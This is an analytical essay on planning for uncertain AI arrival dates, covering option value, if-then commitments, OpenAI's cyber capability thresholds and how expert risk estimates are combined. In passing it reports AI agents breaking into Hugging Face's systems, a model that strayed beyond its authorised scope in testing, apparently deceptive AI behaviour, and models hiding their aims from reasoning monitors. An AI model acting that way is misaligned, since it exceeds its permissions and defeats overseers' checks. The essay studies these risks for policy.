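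MacAskill and Taylor reach a different answer for people trying to improve how well the future goes if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups that use AI. This work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding one is 60% if AI arrives early and 90% if it arrives late. The same improvement would then be worth one and a half times as much with late arrival. But they don't know whether larger improvements are possible on long timelines or short ones, so they only tentatively recommend that these people focus on arrival dates around 2045.

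They call the note rough and warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the short timeline first. Their table supports the warning. If Taylor raised her 57% for 2027 to 65% and her 50% to 58%, her value for 2027 would be 0.278, just above the 0.275 that her percentages give for 2035. She describes the numbers in both rows as "illegible guesses". The two sets of estimates also aren't independent, since the authors work together and share some arguments. The ranking is less reliable than their conceptual point, which is that someone who compares only how much risk she could remove on each timeline has left out half of the calculation.

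### Does work for early arrival carry over?

A commenter on Ord's essay replied that most people should focus on short timelines even if they accept Ord's case for a broad distribution. One reason given was that work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to look less useful in practice if AI arrives early. A method for monitoring today's AI systems might still be useful in 2040, and its inventors will have ten more years of experience. But a training scheme that produces its first graduates in 2033 would be too late to help if AI arrived in 2028.

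In the four-plan example, Fast loses most of its value if AI doesn't arrive early. If it instead kept more than 57% of its value in both later periods, it would beat Mixed. The ministry could then put all its money into emergency measures, even though AI has only a 25% chance of arriving early.

Forethought's note partly agrees, since people who work on short timelines build a research community that can turn to other problems later. But it adds that postponing work for long timelines sometimes has drawbacks. It gives the examples of building a strong AI safety community in China and supporting politicians in junior offices who may rise to more powerful ones, neither of which can be rushed in 2034.

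Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Cotton-Barratt worried that if such work grew too large and gave the impression that AI was sure to come soon, people would take the threat less seriously once the date had passed. The commenter agrees that people working on short timelines should consider such effects, but believes they are usually small. He offers no data, and nobody seems to have tracked a set of projects to see which stayed useful when dates changed. His claim that the effects are small is convincing for technical tools and general skills, but much less so for public campaigns tied to a particular year.

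### How is the work divided now?

There appears to be no published count of how much AI safety work is aimed at each timeline, so people rely on impressions. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival. He thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against it, and may even be betting on it. He bases this on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but admits that the full portfolio is hard to know. In *Propose a debate topic*, a forum discussion from January 2026, he clarified that he was mainly criticizing effective altruists and people close to them for giving long timelines too little attention. He doesn't think most politicians or citizens do this.

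Levin suspects the field's split between early and late arrival isn't far from the one his leverage weights imply. A reader of Ord's essay disagreed with Ord and saw too little work on early arrival. He knew of almost no research on how to solve problems other than keeping AI under control if AI came soon, and he thought too few people were working to slow AI down.

Counting the effort that goes to each timeline would be hard, because many projects serve several. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities might be useful in both 2028 and 2045. A survey could ask each organisation when its projects will become useful, and how useful they would be if AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045. People would still disagree about the right split. If 30% of the field's effort went to the years before 2029, that would be twice the 15% share Greenblatt gives to decisions in that period, but well below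 the 44% that Levin reaches after weighting for leverage.

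## Can planners wait for evidence and adapt?

A grant-maker who can't tell whether AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 can spend a little of her budget now, decide in advance what evidence would make her spend more, and keep the rest until that evidence appears. People who disagree about the dates can agree on such a plan. But the plan fails if the evidence comes too late to act on, or if nobody trusts it.

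### What waiting is worth

A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference gives preservation an extra value if people will learn more about what the valley is worth, and that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should count that value.

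The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. The company can't undo publication, because other people will keep their copies. Publishing brings 2 points of benefit in the first year. After that, it brings another 10 points if the model is harmless, which is 70% likely, or does 15 points of harm if the model is dangerous. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

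| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 4.5 |
| Wait a year without testing, then publish | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait a year and publish only if tests show the model is harmless | 0.7 × 10 | **7** |

If the company only compared publishing now with never publishing, it would publish. Waiting for the tests is 2.5 points better than publishing now, because the delay subtracts 2 points and the chance to learn adds 4.5. Economists call that 4.5 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

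Waiting makes sense only if the outcome is uncertain, the step can't be undone, and there is a chance to learn more first. If the company could recall the weights after a year, it should publish at once and withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. That plan would be worth 9. If the company learned nothing from testing, waiting would be worth only 2.5.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. That assumption often fails for AI. If a company can find out how people misuse a model only by letting them use it, the company learns little by withholding the model. It would learn more from a trial with a few customers, which it can end.

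People who want to "wait and see" about AI usually mean that governments should delay rules or spending. But companies keep releasing models in the meantime, and some releases are harder to reverse than a regulation. People can therefore use option value to argue for early rules if they fear an irreversible release, or for delay if they fear that early rules would entrench a few large companies for decades. The two sides disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo, and they can't determine that from the theory.

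### Plans with a sell-by date

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) turned waiting into a planning method and tried it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, then use scenarios to estimate when that might happen, which is the measure's "sell-by date". They then draw a map, similar to a metro map, of the measures they could switch to at that point.

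In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and measure C would in all but one. Measure B would last only about five more years. If C is much cheaper than A or D, planners can start with C and watch for signs of the scenario in which it fails. In this method, signposts are the things planners watch, and triggers are the values at which they act.

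For the IJsselmeer, the lake that stores much of the country's fresh water, the team defined success as no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They estimated that existing policy would meet that standard for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about 10 more. The government therefore doesn't need to know yet whether the sea will rise by 35 or 85 centimetres by 2100, or whether the population will be 12 million or 24 million.

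Planners do have to be careful about decisions that rule out later options. As the sea rises, the Dutch can let the lake rise with it, so that excess water still drains out by gravity, or they can keep its level down with huge pumps. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer store extra water for droughts by raising the lake.

There is little evidence that the method works. Haasnoot and colleagues based the dates on expert judgement and preliminary modelling, assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate, and concluded only that the approach deserved further testing. The method is also harder to apply to AI, because the sea rises slowly and Dutch planners expect decades of notice, which AI planners may not get.

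### Warning time and lead time

Lead time is how long a measure takes to put in place, and warning time is how long before the need a reliable signal appears. Waiting works if the warning time is longer than the lead time. Suppose a ministry needs two years to recruit and train a team of AI evaluators. If it waits for a signal that comes eight months before it needs the team, it will go without one for 16 months.

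*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends testing a monitoring system for timeliness before anyone relies on it, and notes that researchers have largely overlooked this step. A good signal is hard to design even for rivers. Floods themselves are a poor signal because they are too rare to reveal a trend, and by the time one happens it is too late to adapt. Five years after the Rhine study, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, still treated how to design such systems as an open question.

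The four-plan example shows how a signal becomes less valuable when it comes late. The 80%-accurate alarm was worth 0.59 points because the ministry could still switch to Fast when it rang. Suppose that Fast, if begun only after the alarm, yields 5 points instead of 10 under early arrival, and nothing else changes. Mixed is then the best plan when the alarm rings, but the ministry would have chosen Mixed anyway. The alarm now changes the decision only when it stays silent, which makes Middle the best plan, so its value falls to 0.38 points.

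A loss of just over a tenth of Fast's value, rather than half, is enough to make the ministry stay with Mixed when the 80% alarm rings.

| Accuracy of the alarm | Value if Fast still yields 10 | Value if Fast yields 5 | Gain from being able to start Fast in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the most that the ministry should pay for preparations that let it start Fast at short notice. These preparations are worth nothing with a poor alarm, because the ministry would never use them, and a full point with a perfect one. Good signals and fast responses make each other more valuable, so a government that pays for only one of them may gain little.

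These figures overstate the value of waiting, because they assume that Mixed loses nothing if the ministry postpones it. Suppose that postponing Mixed cuts its yield under early arrival from 6 to 3. A ministry that waits for the result of the 80% alarm before acting then expects 6.53 points, less than the 6.75 it would expect from starting Mixed today and ignoring the alarm. It does better still by starting Mixed today and switching to Middle if the alarm does not sound, as long as switching loses less than about 0.58 points. The Dutch plan has the same structure, with a useful first step that leaves the later ones open.

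### If-then commitments

The best-known attempt to plan for AI in this way is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or further development if those protections aren't ready.

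His main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. The model would meet the threshold if its help gave a novice, such as someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The company could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

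Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use easier tests. If a model can't answer exam questions about biology, it probably can't stand in for an expert. Models pass the easy tests before they can do the dangerous task, so a company can act when a model gets close to being able to do it. Karnofsky calls this gap between passing the tests and doing the task a buffer, meant to give companies more warning time.

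He thought such commitments could appeal both to people who expect dangerous AI soon and to people who don't expect it at all, since the second group would expect the commitments to require little beyond the tests. He acknowledged that companies wouldn't keep voluntary promises forever if large profits were at stake, and that the commitments might not be mature enough to contain dangerous capabilities if they came within a few years. He imagined that governments could begin to write proven commitments into regulation in about two years, around September 2026.

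The promise to delay matters because an AI company can stop training a model, while a Dutch engineer can't stop the sea until the dike is ready. If the company is willing to stop, it has as much warning time as it needs, at least for dangers from its own models.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause as needed. Anthropic dropped it from the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early commitments might include a similar exception, for cases where a company that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. He hoped such cases weren't imminent. But Sarma and colleagues describe 25 days in late 2025 when four companies each released a major model and briefly took the top positions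 on capability tests. When companies are that close, such an exception may apply most of the time.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are the clearest record of how much warning such thresholds provide. Its Preparedness Framework has a High level for dangerous capabilities and a Critical level above it. In late 2025, OpenAI rated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". A later model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High either, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*.

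| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| August 7 | It can't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, is Critical |
| September 1 | It concludes that Astra is Critical |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections |

The February decision was a precaution. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that the model "hits" High, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says only that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and couldn't rule it out. A buffer should lead a company to act before the evidence is definitive, but this also means that nobody knows exactly when OpenAI's models reached High.

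Astra came with much less warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that by September the company believed Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

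In response to the threshold, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release. The new safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The warning gave OpenAI enough time for measures that a company can carry out in weeks.

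OpenAI's models went from a High rating to a Critical one in seven months, which was much too short a time for legislation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires audits only from 2028, at least 17 months after the signature, and legislators needed time before that to write and pass the bill. If a legislature had waited for the High rating before starting work on such a law, no audits would have been in place when the Critical rating came.

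One company's ratings in one field are a small sample, and OpenAI both sets its thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Companies can also change what a threshold requires. Karnofsky records that in 2024, OpenAI's rule let it develop a model further only if the risk left after its protections was High or lower. In 2026, OpenAI described the Critical rating as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release. Astra might have passed under the old rule too, since that rule counted protections, but outsiders can't easily tell.

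Harm can also come before the signal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the evidence about Astra, and the other is a July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened weeks before OpenAI first warned that a model might be Critical. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can evidently hold back a model because of a fault found in testing, whatever capability level the model has reached.

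### RAND wants triggers but distrusts trip wires

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reconsidering their plans. For example, they say officials should revise plans that assume long timelines if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Later in the same report, they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were designed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. They think this is partly because people find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, dispute its significance when AI crosses it, and can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond. They value indicators as a way to organise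 discussion and don't want governments to commit to particular responses.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger only obliges officials to hold a review. The Dutch method allows for this, since some of its triggers start a prepared measure and others start a reassessment of the whole plan. But a review adds to the lead time, and officials who don't want to act can prolong it.

The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. No government had promised to act when AI passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction doesn't show that such promises fail. OpenAI had attached safeguards to its High and Critical levels, and it applied them. A better argument against automatic responses is that a badly chosen threshold would commit a government to a serious mistake. This is a strong reason to avoid automatic bans, but only a weak objection to requirements such as reporting test results.

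Sarma and colleagues are more persuasive when they match different kinds of policy to different kinds of evidence:

| Policy | What should prompt action | What governments need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated dangerous capability | Access to models before release and staff who can test them |
| Innovation | Nothing, since support should be continuous | Stable funding |
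| Employment | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Retraining programmes, unemployment insurance and portable benefits |

A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so officials would act too late if they waited for it to go on sale. They would still have to judge how much practical obstacles limit the danger. Planners can wait to measure AI's effects on jobs before responding only if disruption takes years. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, displaced workers might have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

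### Signals that fail when planners need them

RAND's two example triggers are already hard to use. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and a two-week project takes about 80 hours of work. AI could therefore cross the two-week threshold even though METR's tests couldn't confirm it.

The share of AI research that AI has automated is even more open to dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that growth continues, the figure could pass 50% within months. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, Claude worked under human supervision, and another company might count differently. Sarma and colleagues consider the automated share the most relevant indicator of a sudden acceleration, but they acknowledge that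 only AI companies can measure it well and that competition discourages those companies from sharing it.

Tests also stop being useful for tracking progress once AI systems score near the maximum. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. They named the mathematics test FrontierMath as one designed to last far longer. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. A government relying on this test to track AI progress would have seen the best score rise from near zero to near the maximum in 14 months.

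Sarma and colleagues suggest combining many imperfect signals, keeping some test questions secret, and replacing others every month. This should help with tests that become less informative over time, but it won't settle arguments about what a result means. Having more signals also makes it easier for people to find one that supports what they already believe.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such arguments have already led people to move their threshold for acting. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. AI systems have since done or nearly done these things, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. But in hindsight it is easy to write conditions that have already been met, and "what looked like deceptive behaviour"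 is too vague to serve as a trigger. Still, the exercise is a fair test for anyone who proposes to wait. They should write down now what evidence would convince them, because in two years they may be used to it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025), written by a large international group of experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared for a capability that appears suddenly, or too late to do anything about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the report itself needed two updates within a year of publication because AI advanced too quickly for its annual schedule.

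Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to ease the dilemma. One is an early-warning system that triggers specific protections when new evidence of risk appears, as if-then commitments do. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence delays the developer instead of the regulator. This protects the public better against sudden jumps, but it also keeps harmless models off the market if nobody knows how to prove them safe.

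### Doing the slow work first

Governments can't do much to lengthen the warning they get from AI progress, but they can shorten the time they need to respond by planning ahead. Warning signs are of little use to officials who haven't decided what they would do about them. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends might take and had to improvise.

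Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of two-hour exercises in which policymakers and technical experts respond to an AI crisis. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have reached it already. Across six runs of that scenario, recurring needs included a credible way to verify such claims and the ability to act quickly. These impressions from games can't establish how much faster a practised government would be. But a government can't verify a company's claim in a week unless it already has people who know how to test the model.

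A legislature could do some of its slow work in advance too. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a proposed blueprint that links conditions that may arise, such as a model gaining a particular capability, to possible policy responses. A law written this way could require audits starting the month any model crosses a stated threshold, so legislators would debate the requirement before that happens. Training auditors would still take time, and a legislature that wants them ready has to start paying for the training before it knows whether it will need them.

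## Is one probability enough for catastrophic AI risk?

A legislature that pays for auditors before it needs them is guarding against a harm that may never come. People often express the risk of the worst such harm as a single number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. This number is enough for some decisions, even when the planner is very unsure of it.

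Suppose a precaution costs £15 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. Without it, a planner's expected loss is £100 million multiplied by the probability of the disaster, so she should buy it if that probability is above 15%. This is the cost-loss rule, best known from weather forecasting, under which a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents.

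She may not know the probability. Suppose it is 2% under one theory of the danger and 38% under another, and she finds the two equally convincing. If she faced 1,000 decisions like this, she could expect about 10 disasters among the 500 cases in which the first theory was true and 190 among the other 500. The total of 200 is the same as if the risk had been 20% every time, so she should buy the precaution just as she would if she were sure of 20%.

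She can average the two risks because the precaution works equally well under both theories. It would prevent an expected loss of just £1 million if it worked only when the risk was 2%, but £19 million if it worked only when the risk was 38%, which would still make it worth buying. An AI precaution could work only when the risk is low. For example, a company might rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but if the danger is high because models have learned to hide their aims, that check could fail.

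The averaging also works only for a single exposure. An insurer who covers ten companies against this disaster expects two losses whether each company's risk is known to be 20% or all ten share a risk that is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. But the chance of five or more losses is 3% in the first case and 16% in the second, so she needs larger reserves in the second case.

### Three experts, three averages

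Most planners have to get their probability from experts, who disagree. Suppose three experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 60%, and a precaution costs 10% of the loss it would prevent.

| Way of combining the estimates | Combined risk | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.5% | No |
| Arithmetic mean | 22% | Yes |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the planner converts each probability to odds (1 to 99, 5 to 95 and 60 to 40), multiplies the three and takes the cube root. The result is odds of about 0.093 to 1, or a probability of 8.5%.

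The arithmetic mean suits experts who hold rival theories, only one of which can be right, like the two theories above. The geometric mean of odds suits experts who share a general picture but each make their own errors in judging it. It also responds consistently to new evidence, since evidence that triples every expert's odds triples the combined odds. It has tended to score better than the arithmetic mean on large sets of resolved forecasting questions, but those questions concern ordinary events, and nobody can run the same test on extinction forecasts.

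Changing one expert's estimate can affect the two averages very differently. If the least worried expert drops from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 8.5% to 2%. If the most worried expert instead rises from 60% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 32% and the geometric mean of odds to 14%. A planner who suspects that "0.01%" just means "practically nothing" should be wary of letting it cut her estimate by three quarters.

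Once she has decided how much to believe each theory, though, she has to use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds for risks of 2% and 38% is 10%. If she used that figure, she would refuse to pay £15 million to avoid an expected loss of £20 million.

The choice of average matters in real surveys. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high figures. A government would reject the precaution in the table if it used the median and take it if it used the mean. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the estimate depended mostly on whom the organisers asked. The median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

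The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasts as an academic activity but objects to their use in government. It argues that a state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting openly released models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to demand more than a survey average before imposing a burdensome ban, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk altogether. A government that takes no precautions is also acting on a judgement, namely that the risk is below the break-even point.

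Forecasters can express uncertainty without choosing one probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and promotes additional tools for assessing it. The simplest approach is to keep the whole range of estimates. If they run from 1% to 60%, a planner can take every precaution that costs less than 1% of the loss from a catastrophe and reject every one that costs more than 60%. But most policies people argue about probably fall in between.

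### Multiplying uncertain steps

In 2022, a health economist argued in an entry to a grant-maker's essay contest that people who worry about AI overestimate the risk because they ignore the spread. The essay started from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which a catastrophe happens only if each of several steps does. For instance, safe AI has to be hard to build, and power-seeking AI systems have to succeed in disempowering humanity.

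The economist asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps. Multiplying the central estimates gave a risk of 18.7%. The economist then used a computer to assemble 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and at least 50% in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

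The result is so low because one low answer reduces the product more than one high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the risk to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

Mixing the answers causes part of the effect. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%. Their own forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks between their answers separately at each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the artificial forecasts contain several of the optimist's answers. Real people's answers are less extreme, but someone who thinks AI will be easy to control may well be optimistic about other steps too. When a commenter raised this, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers as a check:

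| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The arithmetic mean calculated from the respondents' own answers is close to the original 18.7%, so most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. The arithmetic mean is the right average for deciding on a precaution, so the essay doesn't show that a planner should treat the risk as 1.6%.

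The six-step structure also affects the answer, since a catastrophe that could happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) models several layers of protection between humanity and disaster, and argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than it first seems because of how the layers are related. Suppose there are four layers, each with a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is about 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if a single cause would defeat them all. A planner who studies each layer carefully but misjudges how they are related could therefore be wrong about the overall risk by a factor of eight.

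### What it is worth to find out

The economist's practical advice, to spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, holds up better than the headline figure. In the example with two theories, a planner who buys the precaution pays £15 million. If she could first learn which theory was true, she would buy it only when the risk was 38%, and would otherwise accept an expected loss of £2 million. Her average cost would fall to £8.5 million, so the information is worth £6.5 million. If she were certain that the risk was 20%, she would have nothing to learn. Two planners with the same probability can therefore be right to spend very different amounts on research.

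The survey answers that best separated high-risk from low-risk forecasts included those on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power. Self-described experts put the chance that people couldn't at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at about even.

Planners can't count on new evidence to settle the dispute over catastrophic AI risk by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

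### When the size of the loss is uncertain

The examples so far have a fixed loss, but the number of deaths in a disaster can vary enormously. Forecasters argued about how to deal with that during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that a single forecast of pandemic deaths makes no sense because the deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total.

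In such a distribution, the chance of a loss greater than *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The next table shows how much the rest of the distribution can differ when a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing more than a million people.

| Tail exponent α | Chance of more than 10 million deaths | Average deaths if there are more than a million |
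|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.5 million |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1.1 | 0.8% | 11 million |
| 1 or less | 1% or more | No finite average |

Forecasters who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about the average toll by a factor of seven or more. A good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the size of a disaster. Cirillo and Taleb estimate from historical data that α for pandemics is below 1, which means the toll has no finite average to forecast, although the world's population limits it in practice. Even with an α of about 1.13, a forecaster would need about 10<sup>14</sup> observations to estimate the average as reliably as they could with 30 observations from a bell-shaped distribution. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo advises treating anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unpredictable in practice.

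Uncertain growth can produce a fat tail by itself. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of *e<sup>r</sup>*, where *r* has an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so large values of *r* quickly become rare. The chance that the growth factor exceeds *x* is then *x*<sup>−1/*m*</sup>, so α is 1/*m*. When *m* is 1 or more, the growth factor has no finite average, even though *r* does.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that planners should design for the extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes. They also want evidence that an activity is harmless before it goes ahead, and early action while it is still cheap, but only for dangers that multiply and threaten everyone. Infections qualify, but car crashes don't, because one crash doesn't cause more.

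Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agree that the forecasts went badly wrong. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in the month after the US state of Georgia reopened, but the actual number was 896. Still, they call the attack on point forecasts a straw man, because serious modellers use the full distribution. They also think it is impossible to plan for "the worst case", since there is always a worse one with a lower probability. A government would still have to decide whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what price.

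Their main objection is that precautions can also do extreme harm. They cite a projection that long lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis between 2020 and 2025. They compare a long lockdown to a ban on all commuting, rather than to seat belts, which cost little and clearly save lives. They accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths seemed possible, but wanted governments to reconsider as data came in. The two sides are closer on the first weeks of a pandemic than their language suggests, and they disagree mostly about how far governments should relax precautions in response to later evidence.

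They also dispute the historical data. Ioannidis and colleagues say that the 72 pandemics behind the estimate of α are the most noticed ones, and that thousands of others with over 1,000 deaths may have gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answer that the estimate stays below 1 when they use random subsets of the 72, but this test can't show the effect of pandemics missing from the records. Suppose historians know of 40 outbreaks with over 1,000 deaths, and half of those had over 10,000. That implies an α of 0.3. If historians have missed another 360 outbreaks with between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the true α is 1.3 and the average is finite. Analysts can reduce this problem by fitting only the very largest events, which are hard to miss, but that leaves them with little data.

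Later checks of COVID-19 forecasts cast doubt on full distributions as a remedy. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. When cases were rising during the big waves, the 95% intervals contained the true number less than half the time. According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. A published distribution can be far too narrow just when people need it, as the distributions for AI test scores were in 2022.

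### Should a planner pay anything to avoid extinction?

In 2009 work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman took the argument about fat tails to its extreme in what he called the dismal theorem. He combined a fat tail with the usual assumption that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are. Suppose an extra pound is worth 100 times as much each time people become ten times poorer, and each tenfold fall in living standards is only ten times less likely than the one before. If the first fall has a probability of 1%, it adds 1 to the expected value of saving a pound for the future. The second adds 10 and the third adds 100. The sum has no limit, so a planner should apparently give up almost everything today to leave a little more for people after a catastrophe.

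William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach total ruin. If the same reasoning applied generally, people should also spend nearly everything on preventing any other remote threat to civilisation, such as an asteroid impact. He added that people can learn about a slow danger and change course before it becomes a catastrophe.

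Weitzman recognised that a limit on how bad ruin can be makes the sum finite. In the example, stopping after the first fall gives 1 and stopping after the third gives 111, so the answer depends mostly on where the analyst sets the limit. Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending, but Weitzman is still right that ordinary cost-benefit figures can depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

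The effect of fat tails depends on the kind of harm AI causes. Extinction has a fixed size, so a planner who gives it a finite value can use the cost-loss rule with a single probability. An AI-assisted pandemic or a cyberattack that spreads from computer to computer could be small or enormous, so the arguments about fat tails apply directly. The warning about growth rates also applies if copies of a harmful system can multiply.

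Cirillo and Taleb could estimate a tail from 72 pandemics, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to make a similar estimate. Nordhaus's hope of changing course is also less secure for AI, since OpenAI's models went from a High cybersecurity rating to a Critical one in seven months. The objection that precautions can themselves do extreme harm still applies to AI, for example if a ban delayed an important medical treatment.

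### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

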